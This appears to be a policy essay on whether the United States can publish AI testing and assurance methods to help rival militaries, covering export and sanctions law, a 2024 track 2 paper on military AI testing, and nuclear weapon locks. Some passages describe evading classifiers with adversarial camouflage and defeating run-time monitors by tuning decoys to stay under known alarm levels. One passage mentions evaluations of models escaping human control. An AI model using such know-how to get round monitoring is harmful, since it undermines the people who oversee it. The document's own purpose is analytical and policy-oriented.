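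The exclusion for published information offers less protection here than one would expect. The same section has separate restrictions on advanced chip-making, which expressly exclude published information, but that exclusion does not limit the restrictions on support for weapons and military intelligence. An author who posts a paper publicly probably has little to fear, because that is hard to describe as a service for a Chinese reconnaissance unit. But an American who reads the same paper aloud to the unit and answers questions can't rely on the paper being public.

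These limits are strictest on help with preventing unauthorized nuclear use, where the shared interest in safety is strongest. Any American expert who helped a rival with the design or operation of a nuclear device would need permission. If the Commerce Department had jurisdiction, it would have to refuse a licence for support that made "a material contribution" to the weapon. The Energy Department has its own rules on nuclear assistance, which take precedence where they apply.

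An exception lets US officials, and contractors who work alongside them, support military-intelligence users as part of a programme authorized by law. It does not extend to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and it doesn't override other statutes, such as the limits on Pentagon contacts with the PLA. The exception would still let an administration use its own experts where a professor would need a licence.

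BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a Commerce Department proposal, would extend the restrictions from military intelligence to military users in general and to military production. The August 2026 text of the restrictions still names only military intelligence. If adopted, the proposal would require a licence to advise an ordinary PLA testing unit, even on matters the ITAR do not cover.

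### Sanctions and publishing

Economic sanctions are a separate body of law that the Treasury Department administers, and a Commerce licence doesn't excuse anyone from them. They usually freeze the property of a named person or organization and forbid Americans to do business with it, including providing services. Most rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Since 1988 the president has not been allowed to use that act to regulate the import or export of informational materials such as books and films, and Congress widened the protection in 1994. An American may therefore send a finished paper to a sanctioned institute.

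Work on unfinished papers has caused more trouble. In 2003 the Treasury told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many engineering journals, that it would need a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. Publishers objected that editing is part of publishing. In 2004 the Treasury decided that the IEEE's ordinary peer review and copy-editing needed no licence, and later that year it gave publishers general permission to work with authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan. The permission excluded the sanctioned governments but covered their academic institutions. A journal's normal editing of an Iranian professor's paper on testing is therefore much safer legally than a joint project with Iran's defense ministry.

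In dealing with China, publishers most often encounter the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits the goods and technology that named organizations may receive. The list includes the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. It doesn't cover published papers, but publishers have not always understood this. In May 2019, after Commerce added Huawei to the list, the IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing some of its papers. Chinese scientists protested, and the IEEE lifted the ban within days, after Commerce clarified the rule. A government that wants Chinese engineers to take part in open research should expect journals and conferences to make the same mistake and tell them in advance what the law allows.

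Treasury sanctions cover at least one part of the PLA that matters for testing. In 2018 the United States blocked the property of the Equipment Development Department, which manages China's weapons development, because it had bought Russian fighter aircraft and missiles. Its staff can read any public handbook, but an American who ran a free course for them could breach both the sanctions and the ITAR, because unpaid services also count.

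### Four cases, from a talk to a hosted tool

Suppose an American professor gives a public talk in Singapore on how to test image classifiers. She uses driving footage and her results are general, so if any export rules cover the subject, they are the EAR. The conference is open, which makes the talk published information, and PLA officers may attend and photograph the slides. She would need approval before she left only if she wanted to include something like a missile seeker's test results. But if an officer asks her over coffee why his own ship's classifier fails at dusk, she should decline to diagnose it, because she would be discussing his weapon rather than her research.

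A closed workshop with a Chinese military academy's staff carries more risk. The organizers cannot rely on the meeting to count as publication, and some guests may be serving officers, which would bring in the ITAR's clause on training foreign forces. Whether the workshop is a defense service depends mostly on what the Americans do there. They can present published papers and discuss how militaries in general might investigate accidents. A two-day class that teaches the academy's staff to test targeting systems would very probably be a defense service, even if all the readings came from a public library.

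There is a large grey area between those two agendas. A worked example can be harmless until a guest substitutes figures from a real weapon. The organizers can reduce the risk by limiting presentations to cleared or published material, agreeing in writing that nobody will bring data from actual systems, and asking the State Department for an advisory opinion beforehand. They also need to check each guest's employer, because the sanctions and the limits on military intelligence depend on it. These precautions make the meeting stiffer, and the guests will learn less about the problems they have.

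Suppose an American team maintains an open-source test harness and a Chinese weapons laboratory reports a bug. The code is published, and the laboratory doesn't need permission to run it. If the reported bug is that the confidence-interval calculation gives a wrong answer for small samples, the maintainers can correct it in the public repository, as they would if a hospital had reported it.

The legal position changes if a laboratory reports that the harness crashes on infrared frames from a missile seeker and asks for help, because the maintainers then know what it is testing. Privately emailing its engineers to help them solve the problem would be assistance in testing a defense article under the ITAR, even if unpaid. Posting the reply in public would publish its contents, but it might still count as assistance because the maintainers would have done the work to get a particular weapon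 through its tests. A sensible policy is to fix only faults that someone can reproduce with public data, discuss them only in public, and refuse files from military systems.

Hosting the harness on the team's own servers is the riskiest of the four. The laboratory would upload its classifier and images, the servers would run the tests, and the team would send back the scores. That is close to literally helping a foreign military test a weapon. If the images showed missile launchers, the team couldn't easily claim ignorance. It could require accounts and exclude military users, but then the tool would no longer reach the people it was meant for.

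The Commerce Department's new rule on remote access adds less to this risk than its title suggests. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally* (2026), the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. So Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could apparently rent time on them abroad. In November 2026 the department issued an interim rule to stop this. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

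The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of the department's measure of processing performance. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Another law firm's summary, Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), describes the rule as mainly targeting operators of advanced chips in data centers outside the United States.

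A test harness for an image classifier needs far less than that. Even eight such chips would use about 1 percent of the allowance. But the threshold applies to the combined use of all the restricted companies that a data center serves, and linked centers are counted together, so a small test service could add to the total at a large commercial site that already has many Chinese customers. WilmerHale lists only one exception to the licence requirement, for commercial recommendation systems such as those that online shops use, so safety testing isn't exempt.

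The rule's legal footing is also uncertain. The Commerce Department backed a bill that would have given it clear authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the department still treats such services to Chinese companies as having been illegal since 2023, which might alarm a host who relied on the earlier advice. Someone who wants to help foreign testers could avoid the question by letting them download the harness and run it on their own machines. The testers would probably prefer this, since few militaries would upload pictures of their targets to an American server.

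### The 2024 track 2 paper on military testing

A closed dialogue that included Chinese experts has already led to a public text on military testing. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes a white paper on testing military AI that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion and revision. The experts wanted to see whether the different delegations could agree on how to test weapons and related systems that depend heavily on AI.

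The dialogue brought together academics and former officials with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, computer science, business and law. Its earlier meetings had American and Chinese participants and an international delegation that included people from Europe, Asia and Russia, but CNAS does not list Russians in the group that completed the paper. As a track 2 text, the paper commits no military to anything, but it does show that Chinese experts were willing to put their names to, or at least take part in, a fairly detailed public position on how militaries should behave.

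The meetings were a track 2 dialogue, but the resulting text is public, so the process is also a useful legal model. The EAR do not restrict drafts that co-authors exchange while preparing a publication, and the text covers military systems in general, with no data from a particular weapon. Participants could therefore discuss the subject in private, write down what they agreed, and give the same document to every military.

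The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), has 22 entries, of which ten cover design and development, five cover deployment, and seven cover standards, accidents and confidence-building. Some are close to what a professional tester would write. Under these, militaries should test a system in conditions as close as possible to those of its use, and keep track of where the data came from. They should test it again before moving it to a different environment and after it enters service. They should also use red teams to look for errors the designers did not expect, and check whether human operators can supervise the system in the field.

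The experts also agreed on more sensitive points. Test plans should identify catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command and control, where a mistake could start a war. Commanders and operators should remain responsible for targeting decisions. The experts warned that a weapon that keeps learning after deployment may enter states that nobody has tested. They asked governments to consider common standards for investigating serious accidents, including whether investigations should cross national borders. In one entry, they asked states to publish parts of their own testing practice, such as the criteria for deciding how rigorously to test a safety-critical component. A government that did so would be using open publication much as this approach requires, although the stated reasons were transparency and trust.

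The paper is much less specific about how to do testing. It asks for "clear performance indicators" without proposing any. It says that errors in weapons using generative AI must stay within "negligible limits", but leaves each military to decide what is negligible. It includes no sample sizes, software or example test results. Several entries ask governments only to consider something, and the paper leaves open whether any practice should become binding. Some of this vagueness is normal for a document that people from rival states have to agree on. American participants also have a legal reason to stay general, because advice becomes riskier as it gets closer to a real system.

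The vagueness matters when someone tries to use the paper, which calls for tests in harsh conditions. Suppose two militaries each test a drone classifier in fog and see no false alarms, one using 300 independent images and the other 30,000. At 95 percent confidence, the first can claim a false-alarm rate below one in a hundred and the second below one in ten thousand, yet both could say they had followed the practice.

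## Which assurance methods can be published without strengthening a rival

Both militaries could have used one formula in the Track 2 paper to work out how many images they needed, without either gaining an advantage. Test results from a real classifier would also have filled the gap, but the other side could have used them to learn how to hide from that classifier. Export law doesn't reliably separate these cases, because an official may clear a document that contains no secrets but still helps a rival's missiles hit their targets. A government that publishes to help a rival therefore needs its own way to choose what to release.

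### Three questions about a method

A method is safe to publish when it does not raise the rival's military performance, publishing it does not expose the publisher's weaknesses, and it works without the publisher's data.

Few safety methods leave performance unchanged, because a weapon that fails less often is usually a better weapon. This gain in performance is the method's capability externality. The case for publishing depends on how large the gain is compared with the accidents the method prevents, and on how much of it the rival would have got anyway. For example, publishing a technique that every statistics student learns adds almost nothing to what the PLA can do.

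Publication can also reveal how strong a country's own systems are. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, which looks at what American and Chinese experts can safely discuss about advanced AI, distinguish this from spreading knowledge of how to build stronger systems. A rival that reads that a country's air-defense classifier fails at dusk learns nothing about building classifiers, but it does learn when to attack. Guest and Williams also point out that if a developer starts red-teaming a model for a particular dangerous ability, others may conclude that the model has it.

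The most practical question is whether a method depends on the publisher's data. If it only works with the publisher's images, the publisher must either share them or release a method that others can't use. A method that works with any images avoids this problem because the rival can supply its own.

These are the answers for seven common methods:

| Method | Raises the rival's performance? | Exposes the publisher's weaknesses? | Works without the publisher's data? |
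|---|---|---|---|
| Test planning | Slightly, by keeping bad systems out of service | Not if the plan is generic | Yes |
| Statistical demonstration of reliability | Slightly, for the same reason | No, though the trial results would | Yes |
| Formal verification | Little for launch controls, more for classifiers | Not unless it describes a real system | Yes |
| Run-time monitors | Somewhat | Only if real alarm settings are included | Yes |
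| Robustness training | Yes, especially against decoys | Only if it shows which attacks the publisher expects | Yes |
| Red-team findings | Sometimes | Yes, for a fielded system | Partly, since the findings may not carry over |
| Operational failure data | Yes | Yes | No |

A bad answer to one of these questions can be enough to rule out publication, whatever the answers to the others. A method should usually be withheld if publishing it would expose a weakness in a fielded system, because that would put the publisher's own forces at risk. A small gain in the rival's performance may be acceptable if the method prevents the kind of accident that could start a war.

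### Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand

The drone's testers needed about 3,000 images to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one ordinary vehicle in 1,000. To get the exact number, count each independent image as a trial and each false alarm as a failure. A classifier with a true rate of exactly 0.001 must have no more than a 0.05 chance of getting through n trials without a failure:

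0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n × ln(0.999) ≤ ln(0.05)

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln(0.999) is negative. Rounding up to a whole number of trials gives 2,995. A classifier with a true rate above 0.001 would have an even smaller chance of passing, so the 95 percent means that a classifier that misses the requirement has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a classifier that passed has a 95 percent chance of meeting the requirement, because that also depends on how good such classifiers usually are.

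A useful publication would go further and explain, for example, how to handle a single failure. Testers who decide in advance to allow one failure need 4,742 trials. If they instead plan for 2,995, see a failure, and then continue to 4,742, they give the classifier two chances to pass. A classifier with a true failure rate of exactly 0.001 would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

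Builders complain instead that the test rejects good systems. A classifier with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 is twice as good as it needs to be, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 28,000. A military that doesn't understand this may decide that the test is unfair and drop it.

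Repeated images of the same vehicle cause the most serious errors. Suppose the 2,995 images show about 150 vehicles, with 20 frames of each, and the correlation between frames of the same vehicle is 0.5. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of images by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5, or 10.5, leaving the equivalent of about 285 independent images. The testers could then claim only that the rate is below roughly one in 95, a limit about ten times higher than the one they thought they had shown.

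All of this is harmless to publish. It changes nothing inside the classifier, describes no American system, and works with whatever images the reader has. It affects the rival's performance only when a commander learns that a system isn't ready and sends it back. An author could illustrate every step with driving footage.

Publishing the labelled images from the trials could help a rival evade the American classifier. The rival could train a stand-in on those images and search for paint patterns that fool it. Patterns that fool one network often fool another trained on similar data, so the rival could develop camouflage without obtaining the real software.

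### Methods that examine a system

Test planning is nearly as safe to publish as the formula. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) already publishes questions that managers should ask about a system's tests. They cover whether the measures of performance suit the conditions of use, whether anyone has tested the parts separately and together, and what would show that it is time to retire the system. A Chinese programme manager could use all of these questions without learning anything about an American weapon.

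A published test plan can list questions about a system without giving the answers, which are where secrets tend to be. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that good military tests should draw on classified threat models and on rare cases that outside companies are unlikely to reproduce. A public plan could still use an invented opponent to explain how to build a threat model.

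Formal verification uses proof instead of trials. For a launch controller, engineers might write the rule that the weapon never becomes armed unless two valid codes have arrived within a minute. A program called a model checker works through every state the controller can reach and either confirms that the rule holds in all of them or returns the sequence of events that breaks it. Of the assurance methods, this is the closest to a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that prevents unauthorized arming of a nuclear weapon. It needs no images, adds almost nothing to the weapon's combat performance, and reveals nothing if the published example is an invented controller.

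Proofs about neural networks are harder. One approach replaces each input with a range and calculates the resulting ranges at each layer. For example, if a label's score is 3a − 2b, with a between 0.5 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the score must lie between 1.1 and 1.6. If no other label can score above 1.0, no image within those ranges can change the result. In a large network, the ranges widen at every layer until the labels' scores overlap and the method proves nothing. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider formal methods for machine learning severely underdeveloped, and inadequate for language models and complex agents. Better proofs for classifiers would also have more military value, because a classifier that provably ignores small changes is harder to fool.

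Run-time monitors detect anomalies, and Guest and Williams put anomaly detection among the methods least likely to spread capability, partly because false alarms and delays can make a system less convenient. In the drone example, a monitor that raises an alarm on one ordinary vehicle in 100 gives the analyst about 1,000 extra alerts a day on top of 109 proposed targets. A well-tuned monitor could still help a rival by stopping it from wasting missiles on things its classifier doesn't recognize.

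A rival would need its own data to use the monitoring method, because the alarm level depends on the inputs its network normally receives. The publisher should keep its own alarm level secret. An opponent who knew that level could design a decoy that stays just within the limit, or trigger so many alarms that the crew switches the monitor off.

### Training a system to resist errors

Robustness training changes the system itself. At each step, the software looks for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to get the changed image right. This makes the network harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

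Whether a state should want its rival to fix a flaw in a military AI system depends on what fools the system. If fog makes a Chinese ship's classifier mistake a ferry for a warship, other governments would want China to fix the flaw. If plywood models of radar trucks fool a Chinese missile, the US Army may be relying on those decoys. Fixing that flaw would prevent few accidents and deprive the United States of a cheap defense.

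The same procedure can train a model to handle fog or decoys, depending on the images used. A publisher can use only fog in its examples, but a reader can substitute decoys. Robustness training therefore fails on the performance question more clearly than any method discussed so far. The case for publishing anything about it depends on how much is already public and what the publisher gains by letting outsiders attack its defenses.

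### Findings about real systems

Red-team findings often combine a general lesson with a usable attack. A team might find that a strip of reflective tape hides a truck from a classifier. If the publisher releases this before it has a fix, it gives its rival a tactic. Waiting for the fix still lets the rival check its own classifier for the same fault, as the publisher wants, but an ally may be running the unfixed version. Publishing the general lesson, that testers should try cheap reflective materials, is less risky than publishing the strip's size and position.

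Publishing techniques for evaluating language models could strengthen a rival. Evaluators try to get a model's best performance on a dangerous task, and their techniques may work just as well for someone who wants the model to do the task. As an example, Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers now build into their models' standing instructions.

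Guest and Williams would share methods for testing whether a model can escape human control before sharing those for testing whether it can help attack someone. A rival would struggle to turn a model's ability to evade its operators into a weapon against another country. But they note that research on whether models can operate and copy themselves without help may be useful to anyone building more independent agents.

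Operational failure data fail on all three questions. Logs from a deployed weapon show where it operates and what defeats it, and a rival that read them could avoid mistakes that took someone else years to discover. Governments can still publish the blank form that operators fill in after a failure. It could have fields for what the operator saw, what the system did, and whether a person intervened. Bucknall and colleagues see a common definition of an AI incident as a basis for national monitoring systems that can exchange reports. China already has something to build on, since RAND notes that all three of its AI regulations in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

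### What governments have already released

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, has published tools that include some of the more sensitive methods. DARPA (2019) announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defenses against inputs that trick machine-learning systems, such as an altered stop sign that a car reads as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA (2021) announced public tools for testing such defenses.

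According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, researchers from IBM, MITRE, Google and other organizations produced a collection of tools and data for testing and defending AI models. Armory, a test platform on GitHub, runs repeatable trials of defenses. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox helps developers attack and defend their own models. The APRICOT dataset contains images of printed patches that confuse object detectors, and Google contributed deliberately ordinary defenses for people to practise on. The collection includes test methods, training methods and data, and none of the data needs to come from a weapon.

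The programme had a military purpose, because developers had to defend AI against attack before armed forces could trust it, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* explained. Yet FedScoop's *DARPA releases toolbox to test AI against attacks* reported that any researcher could use the tools. The programme manager, Bruce Draper, defended this openness by pointing to cryptography. MeriTalk quoted his statement that technology improves if its developers are open to "letting people take a run at things". DARPA was evidently willing to share the defenses with everyone in order to improve them.

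Draper's argument includes the publisher's own gain, which the three questions leave out. If open testing makes American classifiers much harder to fool and Chinese ones only slightly harder, publication can be worthwhile even for robustness training. The argument is weaker for a state that publishes mainly to help its rival, because that state would be releasing methods it already has and would learn less in return.

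The Pentagon also has a programme for ordinary testing software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Kitware, one of the companies involved, says in *CDAO JATIC* that military testers had been building separate tools that often didn't work together. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides approved for unlimited release, lists the programme's tools. One splits a dataset into training and test sets without skewing the mix of subgroups, another looks for wrong labels, and a third turns results into standard reports. The slides also describe a package of open-source tools that teams without their own testing software can install on a local machine or in the cloud.

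These jobs are dull but important, and they score well on the three questions. Finding mislabelled images improves a classifier that someone later retrains, so this work can add some capability. The slides are public, but the tools in them may not all be. A government that wanted foreign testers to use one of these tools would also have to release its code and instructions.

Military testers have also presented JATIC at a scientific conference. Elliot and Mehmood, in *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program*, promised lessons on measuring how data change over time, connecting AI to older systems, and testing continuously. Such lessons can be more useful than software to a military that has tested few AI systems, but they also come closer to revealing where the speakers' own systems went wrong.

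The CDAO's website still listed JATIC among its resources in July 2026, but the office has lost some standing. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense and now comes under the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that some analysts feared the change would sideline the department's AI work, while the office's acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, said it was helping the office move faster. A foreign tester who builds a process around JATIC's free tools depends on an office with other priorities.

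The closest British example is Inspect, an open, civilian framework for evaluating AI models that the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) released. An international network of such institutes used Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot in a joint trial. Bucknall and colleagues think high-level frameworks of this kind probably carry little risk of exposing sensitive information. Inspect provides the software for running an evaluation, and the user can add the difficult or secret questions.

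The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, keeps the test data secret in a new programme, mainly so that nobody can train on it and inflate their scores. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* describes how developers can volunteer models for comparison on data they haven't seen. Secrecy improves the testing in this case, and a rival could copy the arrangement with its own hidden data.

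According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, the Defense Department lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for systems with open-ended uses. A rival that downloaded every American publication would therefore get tools and questions but few agreed standards for deciding when a system is good enough.

### Whether safety research feeds capability

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rival states might cooperate on AI safety. They asked whether work in each area would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm. Written protocols posed the least risk, minimal on all four counts, because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Mechanisms for verifying claims about AI systems also posed relatively little risk. Evaluations and shared infrastructure,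 such as software and computing clusters, were riskier, though the team didn't think states should avoid them.

These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they concern cooperation rather than publication. Publishing removes much of the risk that a partner will plant a backdoor or misuse shared computers, because the rival never gets access to the publisher's systems. But it makes other risks worse, because nobody can see what a reader does with a downloaded file, while partners who share a computing cluster might notice if one of them uses it to build weapons. The "verification" that scored well also includes checks on how much computing a country uses, so the good score doesn't necessarily apply to proofs about a targeting system.

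RAND's January 2025 commentary takes a more cautious view of technical work, with examples of how safety research can become capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, makes a model follow its developer's wishes, good or bad. Developers can train a model on a test of its hacking ability to make it better at hacking. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips, as many in China are because of American export controls.

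Guest and Williams give an example of the interpretability problem in which safety-motivated research seems to have contributed to work on letting models take in more text at once. Neither they nor RAND shows how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and a publisher can't easily predict which papers will have this effect.

One reply to RAND's objection is that its examples are mostly about how to build or train a model. A builder can use the formula for 2,995 trials to find out that something is wrong, but not how to fix it. This reply works for test planning and statistics, but not for a set of hard test images, which a builder could use for training. The best answer is therefore to publish the procedure and keep the test set private.

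RAND's argument for protecting even a few months' lead is strong for a new training technique but weak for statistical methods that have been in textbooks for decades. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that so many software tools already exist that one more may add little.

RAND's preferred subjects, incident reports and risk-management rules, reveal fewer technical secrets, but the Track 2 paper showed that rules without technical content can leave two militaries with tests that differ in size by a factor of 100. The sensible addition to a protocol is old technical knowledge that makes its instructions specific, such as sample sizes, rules for retesting and worked examples with invented data.

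Research on how AI systems behave when they meet other AI systems also belongs on the list. Guest and Williams recommend it, citing the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. No developer can fix such failures alone, because they depend on what other people's systems do. Autonomous ships from rival navies could have the same problem. Research on general rules to keep ships' reactions to each other from spiralling would help both sides, as long as neither had to publish how its own ships respond.

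### Safer weapons in more places

A method can pass all three questions and still cause more accidents. People sometimes take more risks when they feel better protected, an effect economists call risk compensation. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, and says they could help Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously".

The smaller the improvement in safety, the less extra use it takes to cancel the benefit. If a method cuts the accident rate per hour by a tenth, an 11 percent increase in use is enough. If it cuts the rate by nine-tenths, use would have to grow tenfold. Small improvements in reliability are therefore the most likely to backfire, since they may persuade a commander to deploy a system that is still unreliable. RAND is particularly worried about marginally safer but still unreliable AI in military roles where a failure could start a crisis.

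These figures assume that systems keep doing the same job, but a military that trusts its classifier could stop asking an analyst to approve each target. A mistake that used to waste the analyst's time would then lead to a missile strike.

American practice suggests that published testing methods could help a rival field more AI. The Pentagon wants trustworthy AI largely so that it can use more of it, and the CDAO's test questions appear in a guide called *Pathway to AI Readiness*. China's military would probably also see better testing as a way to use more AI, not only as a reason for caution.

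Unlike a seatbelt, which protects a driver whatever the state of the car, a test can show that a system shouldn't be fielded. If a Chinese commander learns that 2,995 test images amounted to only 285, the likely result is a delay, provided the commander is willing to listen. An organization that wants to field the system on schedule may instead choose easy images and use the passing result to certify it.

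People also don't always trust a safer machine. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, test pilots often overrode an AI flying a fighter too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo. If Chinese crews react similarly, better reliability may take longer to change how they use a system than the seatbelt comparison suggests. Training crews to trust the system would speed up that change, and would also raise the system's military performance.

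Launch controls are a difficult case. A proof that a weapon can't arm without two valid codes does better on the three questions than almost any other method, but the fear about Pakistan's readiness concerned the same kind of safeguard. The publisher would have to judge whether unauthorized launch or higher readiness was the greater danger in the rival state. Afterwards, it might see from satellite images that the rival's alert levels had risen, but it would have trouble telling whether its paper had contributed.

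## What publication did and did not carry in nuclear weapon safety

Between 1961 and 1963 the United States let the Soviet Union know, largely in public, that it was fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons, but nobody has firmly shown that this led Soviet engineers to build their own. Thirty years later, American officials refused to share far more elaborate safety devices with China and Pakistan, while American laboratories worked on complex ones with Russia. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* and argues that publication can spread a general idea, but that sharing complex technology built into a weapon requires scientists from both sides who have worked together repeatedly.

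### From a four-digit switch to a lock that ruins the weapon

American officials wanted the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock, because the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with NATO allies. Around 1960 an inspection team found aircraft on alert in Germany and Turkey carrying American nuclear bombs, with allied pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if a pilot tried to take off without orders, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

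In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, gave Kennedy options for fitting locks to the weapons in Europe, and a crash programme followed in June. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains the documents for both. The military had resisted the locks but accepted them largely because commanders could scatter locked weapons in a crisis to protect them from attack, without losing control of them. The worry about risk compensation therefore applies here too, because the lock appealed to its first users partly by letting them take more risks.

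The first locks were mechanical combination locks that blocked part of the weapon. Next came an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code, which the crew entered by plugging a portable device into the weapon. A thief who could enter a code every ten seconds, with no limit on wrong guesses, would get through all 10,000 possibilities in about 28 hours. A competent technician could also wire around the early devices, because engineers had simply attached them to the weapon's electrical circuits.

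By the 1990s designers had dealt with both weaknesses. One late type, Category F, takes twelve digits, which gives a trillion possible codes, and the later locks disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. To keep people from bypassing the lock, designers buried it deep inside the weapon, and in some models they wrapped the lock or the whole weapon in a protective skin. Cutting through the skin ruins the weapon, which must then go back to the factory. The later locks also accept several codes, so commanders can unlock one group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked.

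The idea of a lock that destroys its own weapon is nearly as old as the PAL. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory began working on it in 1961 and had shown by 1964 that it would work. Over the following decades, the lock and the weapon came to depend more closely on each other. The 1962 lock was a code switch in the arming circuit, which an official could explain in a paragraph. To teach another country to build the later version, an expert would have to discuss how that country's warhead fires and which parts should fail when someone tampers with it, a discussion neither side would want to have with a rival.

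Complexity doesn't always go with secrecy, though. American weapons also have devices that guard against accidents rather than thieves, and public sources describe these in surprising detail. A "strong link" isolates the detonation circuit and lets power through only when it receives a particular signal. A "weak link" is a part, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, which fails early in a fire and leaves the circuit dead. Designers must keep the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in a crash or fire below one in a million. Tests and analysis give them confidence that one strong link will fail less than once in 1,000 such accidents, so they use two:

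1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Multiplying the two links' failure probabilities works only if the links are independent, meaning that the same fire won't defeat both for the same reason. AI testers make the same mistake when they count twenty frames of one truck as twenty independent trials.

The signal that closes a strong link is usually unclassified. It only has to be one that a fire or crash wouldn't produce by chance, and publishing it doesn't make that more likely. A permissive action link (PAL) has to stop a person who may have read everything published about it, so governments say much less about how it works.

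### How the Soviet Union heard about the locks

In 1961 the *Saturday Evening Post*, a mass-market American magazine, published an article written with the Pentagon's help. Soviet embassy staff could buy a copy, but the article did not commit anyone in the US government to anything, and a Soviet reader might have taken it for propaganda or a journalist's enthusiasm.

A named official, Defense Department general counsel John McNaughton, then described the locks in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He was speaking at the International Arms Control Symposium, a public academic event in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Senator Humphrey, one of the best-known advocates of arms control in Congress, addressed its last general session on 20 December (*Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament*, 1962). Lazarus and Silverman's *Conference Hears Arms Strategies* covered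 the symposium for the *Michigan Daily*, the student newspaper, which headlined McNaughton's talk "McNaughton Explains Military Restraints". An academic journal published the proceedings the following year.

American diplomats then pointed the speech out to their Soviet counterparts. Moscow could already read it, so they didn't have to hand over a document or open a negotiation. Without that prompt, a lawyer's speech at a Midwestern university could easily have gone unnoticed among everything else American officials said about nuclear weapons that winter. The prompt also gave the speech some value as a signal of American intentions.

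In 1963, conversation replaced publication as the main channel. Officials briefed American academics before that year's Pugwash conference, one of a series at which scientists from both blocs discussed arms control as private individuals. The academics could then talk about the locks with Soviet scientists without representing the US government. The two sides had another chance to discuss the subject at a meeting in Chicago the same year.

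Soviet engineers learned from the speech that a coded lock inside a weapon was practical and that the American military was paying for one, but they didn't get a circuit diagram. Knowing that something works still helps a designer a lot, because it settles whether to try. A Soviet weapons laboratory in 1963 was able to design a four-digit switch, and building its own meant that nobody in Moscow had to trust an American part.

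### Did the Soviet Union copy the idea?

Soviet nuclear weapons eventually had locks that served the same purpose, and the timing fits the claim that the American disclosures prompted them. The other evidence is circumstantial. No Soviet order or design record that mentions the speech or the Pugwash conversations is widely known, though such a record would be the most convincing proof.

Moscow might have wanted better locks on its nuclear weapons even without McNaughton's Ann Arbor speech. Communist Party leaders had worried about generals acting independently long before it. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, they also had tactical nuclear warheads thousands of miles away in Cuba, within reach of an American invasion.

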